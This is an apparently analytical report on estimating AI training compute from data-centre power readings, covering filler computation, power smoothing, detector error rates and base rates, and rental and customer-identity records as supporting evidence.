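Experiments can split the energy among many more jobs. With 80% of its servers in use, the simulated 10 MW training site ran about 10,000 jobs a day, three quarters of which had to queue. Its load was still steady, with half of all readings between 7.0 and 7.3 MW. A steady reading on a slow meter is therefore as consistent with thousands of small jobs as with one very large run. A fast meter should show the difference, because that many independent jobs can't produce a large synchronized swing in power.

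### How AI laboratories divide their computing

Even a company that develops frontier models uses much of its computing for other purposes. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research and development spending went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

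If the 30 MW customer divided its electricity in the same way, it would use about 9 MW to serve users and 21 MW for research and development. Less than 11 MW of the 21 MW would go to final training runs. At 40% utilisation, that would allow about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a third of what the whole 30 MW would allow. The comparison is rough because spending isn't proportional to electricity, and one laboratory's budget in one year may not be typical.

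Other customers probably devote far more to inference. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that it may account for over 90% of all computing with language models. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, because most companies that use language models don't develop frontier models. The customer's line of business can therefore change the likely explanation for its power draw more than the power reading does.

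A new frontier model also doesn't have to use more training compute than the last one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. It attributed this to OpenAI's greater use of reinforcement learning and similar methods on a smaller model. A provider that expected each frontier run to use more energy than the last could have dismissed GPT-5's training run as a minor project.

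### Scientific computing and other work

Simulations of molecules, materials and fluids can keep accelerators as busy as AI does. Jain and colleagues used 18 programs to measure how similar the power draw of simulations and AI can be. They recorded how often an MI300X chip drew each level of power above half its rating, and grouped programs with similar distributions.

In a comparison by Jain and colleagues, training a language model with 7 billion parameters fell into the same group as some inference with that model and as DeePMD, a molecular simulation that uses a neural network. Other language-model inference fell into a group with two conventional simulation programs, LAMMPS for molecules and LULESH for fluids under shock. The closest match for a newer language model was MILC, a particle-physics program.

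The same program could also move from one group to another when its settings changed. Inference with one Llama model drew relatively little power when batches were small, but behaved more like the high-power simulations when they were large. A provider that had recorded a customer's usual work might therefore mistake a change in batch size for a new kind of job.

These results are strong evidence that a chip's power levels don't show what work it is doing. They are weaker evidence about the rhythm of its power draw, because the method ignored the order of the readings. Jain and colleagues also wanted to choose suitable clock speeds for each program, so they had no reason to look for a rhythm typical of training.

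Some scientific programs do draw power in a regular cycle. LSMS, which calculates the properties of materials, uses the accelerator for only one step of each cycle and runs the rest on ordinary processors. Jain and colleagues recorded bursts above the MI300X's rated power, separated by long periods near idle, in cycles lasting tens of seconds. Those cycles are too slow for the tracker's search range. But Meta's largest training run may have had a cycle of about six seconds, and a provider that extended the range to catch such slow runs would have to avoid flagging programs like LSMS.

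Kimpson and colleagues simulated a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training, and all three of their detectors labelled every recording of it as training. This was almost inevitable, because they created the program's power draw from that of simulated training, with more gradual rises and falls. The result illustrates their broader point that no detector can separate two jobs with the same power draw, but it doesn't show how often real scientific programs have such a cycle.

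Cryptocurrency mining and video processing should be easier to separate from training at the cluster meter. Both can match a training run's average draw, because mining can keep every chip at high power day and night, and video processing can do much the same while there is a long queue of files. But each chip can work on its own calculation or piece of video without waiting for the others, so the total draw shouldn't pulse.

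Average power draw and the presence of a rhythm are not enough to distinguish a scientific simulation from a training run. The provider would also have to know the rhythms of the programs its customers run. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their own instruments.

### Which customer did the training

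A real training run may belong to someone other than the suspected customer, most obviously when one meter covers several customers. Suppose three companies share a 30 MW supply, and one of them uses 12 MW to train a model while the others run chatbots. Treating the whole load as one run would give an estimate of 8.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, but the actual run would have done only 3.5 × 10^25. The rhythm in the total load would come from one company, but an observer could not tell which one from the meter.

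Separate meters would solve this problem, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* notes that small and medium-sized colocation companies often have limited information about power draw at each rack or server. These companies typically run sites of 500 kW to 20 MW.

A large cloud company can usually tell which customer rented which server, but not what the server is doing. Patel and colleagues explain that customers often run their own models inside virtual machines, software environments that the cloud company's infrastructure teams treat as black boxes. So the company may know exactly how much power a customer's servers draw without knowing which model is running or whether the customer is training it.

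The customer may also be a reseller. If it divides the 30 MW equally among 30 clients, each has about 950 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, could do about 2.9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The provider would see one customer with nearly enough computing power for a run of 10^26 operations, although none of the clients could have reached even 10^25 in that time. Rental records could show that the chips were divided this way, but only if they include the reseller's clients.

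Power draw can also make a training run look smaller than it is, because one run can use several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could allow groups of around 5,000 chips to carry out a large run together. A group of 5,000 H100s would draw about 5 MW and could do 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Seven such groups could do 1.1 × 10^26 in the same time. Each site's power draw would suggest a run just above the European threshold, but the combined run would exceed the former American one.

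According to the same report, developers are likely to prefer a few large data centres if there are no legal limits on large runs. An honest customer might still spread a run over several sites if no single site has enough chips or electricity. Power draw could then help to link the sites. If they exchange results in every cycle, their power draw should have the same cadence, and a fault that slows one site should slow the others too.

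That evidence is weaker if the sites exchange results only after many cycles, as some distributed training methods do to reduce traffic between sites. Each site can run at its own speed between exchanges. Finding the connection would also require fast power readings from all seven sites, and the customer may have rented them from several providers.

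## Idle machines, filler computation and power smoothing

Some of the electricity that a provider correctly attributes to a customer will have gone to machines that were waiting for work, and some may have gone to calculations run only to use power. Operators also smooth the power draw of training clusters to protect the grid, which can remove the regular fluctuations that make a training run recognisable. All of this can happen without anyone trying to mislead the provider.

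### Electricity that does no useful computing

The idle H100 server at Brookhaven drew 22% of the highest power that Latif and colleagues could get it to draw. Idle draw depends on how the operator configures the machines. *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (Bizo, 2025) suggests that operators of training clusters could switch off energy-saving sleep states so that power doesn't fall as far between bursts of work. A provider that subtracted an ordinary server's idle draw from such a cluster's reading would subtract too little and overestimate the computation.

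Large training runs need spare servers to replace the ones that fail, but idle spares add little to the total power draw. A thousand idle H100s and their servers would draw about 0.23 MW, less than 1% of the customer's 30 MW. Interruptions can waste more energy. Meta's largest Llama run spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so interruptions could have wasted up to 10% of the energy if the chips spent the lost time repeating work, or about 2% if they sat idle.

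Chips also wait while a job is running normally. Nowicka (2026), in *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI data centres in Europe, collects several estimates:

- In some systems, preparing the training data takes up to 65% of the time of each pass through it.
- When developers divide a model into stages that run on different chips, waiting for other stages typically takes 15 to 30% of the chips' time.
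- Chips spend 14 to 32% of their hours exchanging results without computing anything in parallel.

Inference chips can sit idle when user demand is low. The same study reports that peak demand for chatbots can be three times higher than demand in quiet hours, and that peak demand for coding assistants can be more than 30 times higher than the overnight minimum.

A facility's power draw also includes equipment other than the accelerators. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with a computing budget of 150 MW and about 83,000 GB200 accelerators, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At Meta's initial limit of 960 W each, the accelerators could draw about 80 MW, or 53% of the budget. The network between them takes another 8 to 9%, and the remainder covers ordinary processors, memory, storage and power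 conversion losses. Cooling, which is not included in the budget, used more power in summer, at times more than Meta had planned for. A facility meter can therefore show an increase on a hot day when the accelerators are doing the same work.

Ardestani and colleagues found that the rack readings needed correcting because the racks' power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks drew. The supplies also average their readings over one second, and Meta stores a value only every few seconds, so the routine rack data from a cluster built for frontier training is too coarse to show a power pattern that repeats every second.

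### Where the 30 to 40% utilisation figure comes from

The evidence is weak for Nowicka's claim that clusters shared by many customers often have a utilisation of 30 to 40%. The figure would be a strong reason to distrust energy-based estimates if it meant that the chips sat idle for most of the day.

In the detailed discussion of shared clusters, Nowicka relies on a range of 35 to 45% from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association for technology companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *response to EUDCEAR's second technical report* (2025) gives no measurement or source for the range. The passage is about GPUs "in production environments" and doesn't mention clusters with many customers. DIGITALEUROPE was also arguing against a proposed efficiency rating based on chips' theoretical speed, and a large gap between theoretical and real performance helps that argument.

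The 35 to 45% figure is a share of theoretical peak performance, not of time in use. A well-run training job on a dedicated cluster achieves about the same. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% for a frontier run, and the European Commission used 50% in its example. The figure therefore isn't evidence that shared clusters do less work than dedicated ones.

The two meanings of utilisation also imply very different power readings. Nowicka says a large facility at 40% GPU utilisation uses close to its full power. That is plausible if the chips are always busy and achieve 40% of their peak rate. If they are fully loaded 40% of the time and idle the rest, the Brookhaven measurements imply an average of 4.5 kW per server, or 53% of full load.

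Shared clusters may well be less busy, because each customer's demand varies and the operator needs enough capacity for the peaks. Nowicka mentions studies of commercial clusters that found average utilisation of 30 to 70%, a range too wide to use as a correction factor. Nowicka also includes an estimate that European data centres use 44% of their contracted grid capacity, but it mostly covers conventional data centres and doesn't measure how hard their chips work.

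### The same energy for different amounts of work

Suppose two clusters of H100s each use 21.6 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, an average of 30 MW at the servers. Cluster A trains one large model and is busy 95% of the time. Cluster B serves many small customers and is busy 40% of the time. As before, each chip accounts for 1.05 kW when busy and 0.23 kW when idle.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
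| Average power per chip | 1.01 kW | 0.56 kW |
| Number of chips | 29,700 | 53,600 |
| Utilisation while busy | 40% | 15% |
| Operations in the month | 2.9 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 |

Cluster A does three and a half times as much computation as cluster B with the same electricity. Most of the gap comes from cluster B's chips doing less computation while busy, for example because they work on small batches. Idle time explains the rest. If cluster B also achieved 40% utilisation while busy, it would do 2.2 × 10^25 operations, only a quarter less than cluster A. The example slightly overstates the gap, since a chip at 15% utilisation would probably draw less power than one at 40%.

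Newer chips in cluster A would widen the gap. Using Meta's planning model, Ardestani and colleagues estimated that a 150 MW data centre does 1.9 times as much training with GB200s as with H100s. If the same ratio held here, cluster A would do nearly seven times as much work as cluster B.

Knowing the number of chips would reveal cluster B's idle time, but not its low utilisation while busy.

### Filler computation

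Filler computation keeps chips drawing power when they would otherwise be waiting. Operators use it because the power swings of large training runs can damage equipment. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports swings of tens of megawatts in Google's training clusters, repeating as often as every few seconds for weeks or months. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded a large training job on racks of H100s and found most of the variation in power draw between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Both studies measured the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues could only simulate, but neither tested whether it distinguishes training from other work.

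Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains one method. A second program shares each GPU with the training job and repeats these steps:

1. It sends the GPU a tiny task that does almost nothing, and times how long the task takes.
2. If the task finishes quickly, the GPU is idle, so the program starts small matrix multiplications to use power.
3. If the task takes somewhat longer, the GPU is busy, and the program changes nothing.
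4. If the task takes longer still, the filler is getting in the way of the training, and the program stops the filler immediately.

The measurements have to be quick because the gaps are short. In Oracle's example, each measurement combines 100 of these tasks and takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, so the program can react to a change in about five milliseconds. The GPU's standard power readings are too slow for this because they can lag by tens of milliseconds.

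Oracle shows the method keeping power fairly stable on an artificial workload that switches between busy and idle. Oracle also uses the method in its cloud and says it slows training only minimally, but doesn't publish figures for the slowdown or the extra energy used.

Microsoft built a similar system called Firefly. According to Choukse and colleagues, it could raise a GPU's draw to its rated power while slowing training by less than 5%. Firefly needs the customer's cooperation because cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly. A fault in the filler can also crash the training job.

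Meta chose filler computation that runs continuously. It draws nearly 800 W on an otherwise idle GB200 and backs off when it detects that the training job needs the same circuits. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3%. They report that the filler completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a cluster spanning a whole data-centre region. This is the clearest published evidence that a real training run can have no visible cadence in its power draw.

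Filler raises the low points of the power draw towards the high points, so the meter shows a flatter, higher load. The provider would overestimate the useful computation if it treated all the energy as training. It couldn't correct the estimate by checking how busy the chips were, because filler keeps them busy too. Choukse and colleagues note that GPUs have no separate activity or power counters for each program running on them.

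Google instead uses the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, to smooth the power draw of its own accelerators, called TPUs. The compiler finds the points where chips have to synchronise and spreads the work more evenly around them. In a test on a realistic workload, Gan and Ranganathan found that this cut the power swings by nearly 50%, slowed the work by less than 1% and slightly raised average power. If the 30 MW customer's draw normally swung by 9 MW, a swing of about 4.5 MW would remain, which a fast meter could still detect.

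### Power floors, ramp limits and caps

GB200s have built-in power-smoothing controls. The customer or the cloud provider can set how fast a chip's power may rise or fall, the lowest power it may draw during a job (the power floor), and how long it stays at that floor after the work stops.

The effect on the cadence depends on how high the floor is. Suppose a chip draws its full rated power when computing and 70% when exchanging results. A floor of 65%, which Choukse and colleagues tested on hardware with an artificial workload, would not change this 30% dip. A floor of 90%, the highest the GB200 allows, would reduce the dip to 10% and the customer's 9 MW swing to about 3 MW. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker still found about half of the simulated training runs after stronger smoothing than this, so a 3 MW swing might well remain detectable.

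Maintaining a high power floor uses extra energy. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their recording of real training, total energy rose by 10.5%. A provider that ignored this increase would overestimate the computation by the same percentage, which is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

These controls can also hide interruptions. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a "power burner" in the GB200's successor that keeps a chip's draw constant after its work stops. The burner switches off at once if the work resumes, and otherwise lowers the power gradually. The frequent stops in a run like Meta's could therefore look shorter on a meter, or not appear at all, depending on how long the operator lets the burner run.

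It isn't clear how long operators will rely on the built-in controls. Oracle says Nvidia's power smoothing wears out after one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues consider the GB200's expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years of service, but say its durability in real training is not yet known.

A power cap trims the peaks in power draw but leaves the rhythm in place. It can also reduce the energy needed for a given amount of work. In Meta's projections, lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W cut power by 16.7% and training performance by only 5%, so the same work would take about 12% less energy. Meta later settled on 1,020 W. A provider that assumed the rated 1,200 W when estimating the number of chips from a power reading would therefore get too low a number.

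Caps can also change during a job. Meta's control software, Dimmer, lowers the limits of the chips on a circuit when their combined draw reaches 97% of the circuit's capacity. The other chips in a training job must then wait for the slowed ones, so their power falls as well. Ardestani and colleagues tested this with a one-minute surge, and the lower-priority chips stayed capped for another six minutes. A drop in a customer's power may therefore result from someone else's job on the same circuit.

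### Storing energy in racks and on site

Energy storage can flatten the power draw without wasting power on filler computation. A capacitor or battery charges while the chips draw little and discharges while they draw a lot, so the draw from the supply stays close to the average. Choukse and colleagues favour placing storage in the racks, and simulated how it would smooth the power draw they had recorded.

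Nvidia has built power smoothing into its GB300 racks, whose power supplies contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. When Nvidia tested these power supplies in a GB200 rack training a language model, they largely eliminated fluctuations in the power supplied to the rack and lowered its peak demand by 30%.

By a rough calculation, the capacitors are too small to smooth a slow cadence. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 W for 70% of each cycle and 700 W for the other 30%, an average of 910 W. To keep the total draw at that average, the capacitors have to absorb 210 W during the low part. In a one-second cycle, that takes 63 joules, almost exactly what they hold. In a six-second cycle, which Meta's largest Llama run may have had, it takes 378 joules, nearly six times as much. Rack capacitors alone might therefore leave the cadence of some of the largest runs visible.

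The *EasyRider* prototype uses a battery in the rack's power supply to keep the rack's power draw from changing faster than the grid allows, without changes to the customer's software. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that also blocks fluctuations at particular frequencies, for any training job. A provider could install either without the customer noticing, but would then lose the training signal at its own meter outside the rack.

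A large battery for the whole site could handle even slower changes. But *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls it an open challenge to design a control system that smooths such loads well. For changes that take less than a second, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends supercapacitors, since they tolerate very frequent charging and discharging better than batteries.

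### Where a second meter would help

Storage hides fluctuations in power draw only from meters on its grid side. The chips' power draw still rises and falls, and Nvidia designed the wiring inside the rack to carry those fluctuations. A fast meter between the capacitors and the chips would detect them. If the storage is a site battery instead, fast meters on the racks would be enough.

Filler computation, by contrast, makes the chip itself draw the extra power, so a power meter closer to the chip would record the same flat load. A very fast probe might catch the few milliseconds before Oracle's filler reacts, but Meta's filler is always running and may not leave such gaps. The provider would probably need evidence other than power draw.

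| Method | Cadence at the facility meter | Total energy for the same work | Where a second meter could find the cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's filler | Removed | Higher, by an unpublished amount | Probably nowhere |
| Google's compiler | Nearly halved | Slightly higher | Any fast meter, but weaker |
| 90% power floor | Reduced by about two thirds if the dip was 30% | 10.5% higher in simulation | Any fast meter, but weaker |
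| Power cap | Still present | Usually lower | Any fast meter |
| Storage in racks | Largely removed if the cycle is short | Almost unchanged | Between the storage and the chips |
| Site battery | Depends on the control system | Almost unchanged | At the racks |

Real clusters may combine several of these methods. Choukse and colleagues recommend using controls on the chips to smooth power changes when training starts and stops, and energy storage in the racks to smooth the regular swings while it runs. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) also treats software smoothing as a supplement to other measures.

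The operator may also have a use for the second meter. Choukse and colleagues propose that data centres continuously monitor the frequencies in their power draw so they can slow or disconnect a job if smoothing fails. If that monitor is on the chips' side of the storage, its records would contain the cadence even if the load at the grid connection were flat.

### Why more training runs will have a flat load

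Other utilities may set limits like Southern Company's, because long transmission lines can resonate below 1 Hz and neighbouring power plants between about 1 and 2.5 Hz. Choukse and colleagues give an example of utility requirements that restrict power variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which covers the tracker's whole search range. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes reliability guidance that also points to limits on repeated power swings as a condition of grid connection.

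A customer with a flat load may therefore just be complying with the utility's rules or using racks that came with capacitors, or the provider may have turned on the smoothing, so a flat load isn't evidence of concealment. It also doesn't count against training, since Meta's cluster was training when its pulses disappeared.

The provider's settings can be more informative than the flat power reading. If smoothing is optional and a customer asks for it on thousands of chips, the customer probably expects to run a large synchronised job. This evidence is not available if smoothing is standard on every rack.

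## False alarms, missed runs and base rates

Some inference has a power draw that looks like training, and training can look like inference when its power draw is smoothed, so any test based on power draw will make mistakes. When a test flags a customer, the chance that the customer is really training depends on the test's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of tested customers who are training.

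### Turning a flag into a probability

Rahman and Tajdari's detector flagged 98.9% of the 30-second windows that came from training and 3.06% of those that didn't. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 customers once each, 1% of them are training, and the detector's error rates are the same for customers as for windows. The detector would flag nearly all of the 10 customers who are training and about 30 of the 990 who aren't, so only about 25% of the flagged customers would be training.

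Bayes' rule gives the answer for any base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the test flags training divided by the rate at which it flags other work. Here it is 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. If 1% of customers are training, a flag raises the odds that a customer is training from 1:99 to about 32:99, a probability of about 25%. If half are training, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to about 32:1, a probability of about 97%.

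The rule also works when the detector doesn't flag a customer. The ratio is then 1.1 ÷ 96.94, or about 0.011.

| Share of customers who are training | Chance of training after a flag | Chance of training without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 1.1% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their detector's flags were correct, but most of the runs they tested were training runs. At a provider where few customers train models, a much smaller share of the same detector's flags would be correct.

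The detector also estimates a probability of training for each window. This estimate has a built-in base rate of 50%, because Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted the detector. If the estimates are accurate at that base rate, an estimate of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 1%, the same ratio would mean only an 8% chance of training.

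A provider can set the threshold the estimate must reach before the detector flags a customer. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a provider would want a stricter threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. When the base rate is low, a stricter threshold can make each flag much more reliable. If it cut the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would rise to 160. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged customer was training would then be 62%.

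### From training to frontier training

The detector responds to training of any size, so a flag could mean a frontier run or a small research project. Cluster size and rental length are much better evidence of a frontier run than the flag is.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 train models of some kind and five train frontier models. If the provider tests everyone, the detector flags about 989 customers who are training models and 275 who aren't. At most five of those 1,264 customers, or 0.4%, are training a frontier model.

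Suppose the provider checks its rental records and finds that only 20 customers had enough chips for long enough to do a frontier run. These are all five frontier developers, five customers training smaller models, and ten running inference. Before the provider looks at any power readings, there is already a 25% chance that a given customer on the list is training a frontier model.

The detector would probably flag all ten customers who are training and none of the ten running inference. A flag raises the chance of frontier training to only about 49%, because half of the customers who are training are working on smaller models. The detector improves the odds by a factor of less than 3, compared with more than 600 for the rental records.

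The customer drawing 30 MW would already be on such a list, so the provider should start from the share of frontier developers among its largest customers, which may be far above 1%.

### Testing the same customer many times

A provider that monitors power draw continuously tests each customer many times. The tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* has a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window. A day contains 288 such windows, so a site with no large training run would produce about 2.9 false alarms a day, or 259 in 90 days. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is about 94%, so a provider that treated any single alarm as a sign of training would soon flag almost every customer.

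Rahman and Tajdari's detector has the same problem on a larger scale, because it evaluates each chip separately. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, it would produce about 88 false alarms a day on one chip and about 2.5 million a day on 28,600 chips.

The number of alarms is much more informative than any single alarm. In the simulations, an honest customer's training run triggered the tracker in nearly every window. If false alarms are independent, ten or more would occur on fewer than one day in 1,000. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a similar counting rule, and it wrongly flagged two of 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. But the provider has to decide in advance how long to watch, because each extra check of the count adds another chance of a false alarm.

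They also tested a method that lets the provider stop at any time. It does the following for each window:

1. It compares the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and calculates p, roughly the share that scored at least as high.
2. It converts p into e = 1 ÷ (2√p), so a rarer score gives a larger number.
3. It multiplies e by the values from all the earlier windows.
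4. It raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000.

The method works like betting repeatedly that the customer is training, starting with one dollar and staking everything each time. If the customer isn't training, each bet returns on average no more than the stake, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most 1 in 1,000. The provider raises an alarm only at that point, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1% however long it watches.

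A window that scores higher than all 5,000 simulated ones has an e of about 35, so two such windows in a row can raise the alarm. A window with a typical score for inference has an e of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is consistent with the 0.1% target.

While a customer runs only inference, the product typically shrinks by a factor of about 10^24 a day, so if a training run began after a month of inference, the method could need more than a day to detect it. The provider could restart the calculation regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

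### Errors that persist at one site

The 0.1% guarantee requires errors in different windows to be independent, which they may not be at a real site. A customer whose batch inference has a regular cycle could trigger the tracker in every window for weeks. The method would treat the same mistake as new evidence 288 times a day, and could raise an alarm within minutes. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a site's background load could link its false alarms in this way, and recommend setting the error rate from that site's own recordings.

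Longer monitoring doesn't prevent false alarms from jobs that always look like training. Suppose one in 100 of the customers who aren't training runs such a job. The likelihood ratio for a flag then can't exceed 100, however long the provider watches. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged customer is training is at most about 50%.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate might have a similar problem. If the detector misjudges about 3% of the windows from every job, the provider can largely remove the error by averaging over many windows. Averaging won't help if the detector instead misjudges nearly every window from 3% of jobs.

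### Why laboratory error rates may not carry over

These calculations all use error rates from laboratory tests or simulations, and the jobs a provider's customers run may differ from the test cases. Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked well on types of Nvidia chip that were new to it, but they didn't test AMD or Huawei chips, or those that Google and Amazon design themselves. They say they also left out common kinds of work, including data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. Detectors can also mislabel a familiar kind of job in a new setting. One fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings labelled all the prompt reading in another set of recordings as training.

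The detector's overall false-alarm rate depends on the mix of work customers do, even if its accuracy on each kind of work stays the same. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of customers who mostly generate text and 20% of those who mostly read prompts. If 90% of the customers who aren't training mostly generate text, the overall false-alarm rate is 2.9%. If only half do, it is 10.5%. At a base rate of 1%, that change in the mix lowers the chance that a flagged customer is training from 26% to 9%.

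A provider could try to measure the false-alarm rate on its own customers, but very few rent at frontier scale. If it tested 15 large customers that it knew weren't training and got no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 such customers, again with no false alarms.

### What a missing signal rules out

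The evidence is strongest when the power draw is low, because an average below about 4 MW over 90 days almost rules out 10^26 operations on the metered machines.

High power draw with no visible rhythm is much weaker evidence against training, even when a fast meter records it, because a frontier run may have a slow cadence or a smoothed load. If the tracker could find no rhythm in half of all frontier runs, a flat reading would lower a 25% chance that a customer is training a frontier model to only about 14%. The real share of such runs is unknown.

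Detection rates also fall when an operator disguises the work, so the absence of a flag is weaker evidence about a customer with a reason to hide. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate was as low as 43% against the hardest disguises. At that rate, the absence of a flag would lower a 50% chance of training to 37%, compared with about 1% if the customer did not disguise the work.

### A reason to ask or grounds to accuse

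Whether a 25% chance of training is enough to act on depends on what the provider plans to do. Let W be the cost of acting against a customer who isn't training, and M the cost of failing to act against one who is. Acting makes sense if the chance of training is greater than

W ÷ (W + M)

Asking a customer an unnecessary question does little harm. If missing a frontier training run is 50 times as bad, the provider should ask whenever the chance of such a run is above about 2%. Cutting off an innocent customer is much more serious, because it could interrupt the customer's business and force it to reveal confidential work to clear itself. If that is three times as bad as letting a real run continue, the provider should cut off the customer only when the chance is above 75%, so a 25% chance would justify asking but not disconnecting.

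A missed run can also do harm. A developer might avoid the risk assessment that EU law requires, or a restricted company might use computing power without the US licence it needs. But a frontier run usually takes months, so a provider that misses it in the first week may still notice it later.

Police in Sacramento, California, treated high electricity use as grounds for accusing people. For a decade, the city's electricity utility searched its customers' records for signs of illegal cannabis growing and sent the police more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The foundation is a digital-rights group that sued the utility and the city on behalf of residents, so this is one side's account. The utility's analysts admitted that high use could come from air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house. The threshold for suspicion still fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours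 a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, which is less than the 3,500 one analyst admitted to using in a month at home.

After one mistaken tip, sheriff's deputies went to Alfonso Nguyen's home, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him. EFF says that he had never grown it and used more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen*, Nguyen (2025) told the court that the actions of the utility and the sheriff's office had made him fear for his physical safety.

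The timing of electricity use could be as misleading as the total. At another home, the utility's analysts allegedly told investigators that its load came from "4 to 5 grow lights" running from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to EFF, someone there was mining cryptocurrency (*A power utility is reporting suspected pot growers*).

The utility searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year at police request, according to Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento*. Even a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 6,500 innocent customers in each search. EFF doesn't report how many of the tips were right, so nobody can calculate the real false-alarm rate from its figures.

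In 2024, regulators in Maine rejected a utility's request to report suspected cannabis growers to police, although the utility claimed a high success rate. Utilities there give police customer data only in response to a subpoena that a judge has vetted, according to ABC News' *Maine regulators reject utility proposal to report suspected marijuana grow operations*. Police can therefore use electricity data in an investigation they have already begun, but a utility can't start one by reporting a suspicious load. Another Maine utility had urged caution, citing a 100-fold increase in electricity use that temporary heaters and fans caused after a flood, according to ABC News' *Utility company's proposal to rat out hidden marijuana operations to police*.

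A compute provider can ask its customer about an unusual load. In the example with 20 large customers, it could ask all of them what they are running, whether or not the detector flags them. Power draw would then be more useful for checking their answers. If a customer says it only runs inference but the tracker finds a steady rhythm for days, the provider has good reason to ask again, though the cause may be batch inference.

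## Other evidence that would strengthen the inference

A provider that finds a steady rhythm in a customer's power draw can look for the cause in other evidence, some of which is already in its billing system.

### Rental records

The provider knows which chips it assigned to the customer, for how long, and how it connected them. It can use these records to replace several of the assumptions behind an energy estimate with known values. If the records list H100s, the provider can drop the rows for A100s and B200s from its calculation. It also no longer has to infer the number of chips from a meter reading that may include cooling.

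Heim and colleagues suggest using the network layout to see which machines could have worked on the same job, which power draw doesn't show. Servers can share an ordinary large training run only if they can exchange data quickly. If the 30 MW customer's chips were in thirty separate clusters with slow links between them, one large run would be unlikely. If they were all on one fast network, the customer may have asked for a layout that running a chatbot doesn't require, though this would be weak evidence of training if the provider sells only one layout.

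The type of rental is weaker evidence. Providers rent servers on demand, billing by the second or hour, or reserve them for days or months. A reservation suits a training run, which needs a fixed block of machines for weeks, whereas a chatbot's operator can add and release servers as demand changes. But many companies reserve machines simply because it's cheaper.

None of this requires new equipment or reveals anything the provider didn't already know, and Ansari rates it as usable today. The main weakness is coverage, because each provider sees only its own customers and a company that owns its chips has no outside provider.

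### Customer identity and pooled records

Providers already collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they connect from. Customers can fake much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank investigates a high-risk client's real owners and may commission an intelligence report on them. Doing this for every cloud customer would be far too expensive, but few customers rent at frontier scale.

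Knowing who is behind the contract can reveal that the customer is a reseller, or what line of business it is in, but not what ran on the machines.

A customer can also divide a run among several providers, just as some bank clients split a payment to stay below a reporting limit, a practice banks call "structuring". A provider can easily add up one customer's use across its own data centres, but adding it up across companies requires sharing commercial secrets with competitors, which may also raise antitrust problems.

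Ansari describes a lighter scheme, proposed by Egan and Heim. Each provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, and the 30 MW customer would reach half of that in about 51 days. The scheme doesn't require access to the customer's code or data, but somebody still has to combine the totals from different providers.

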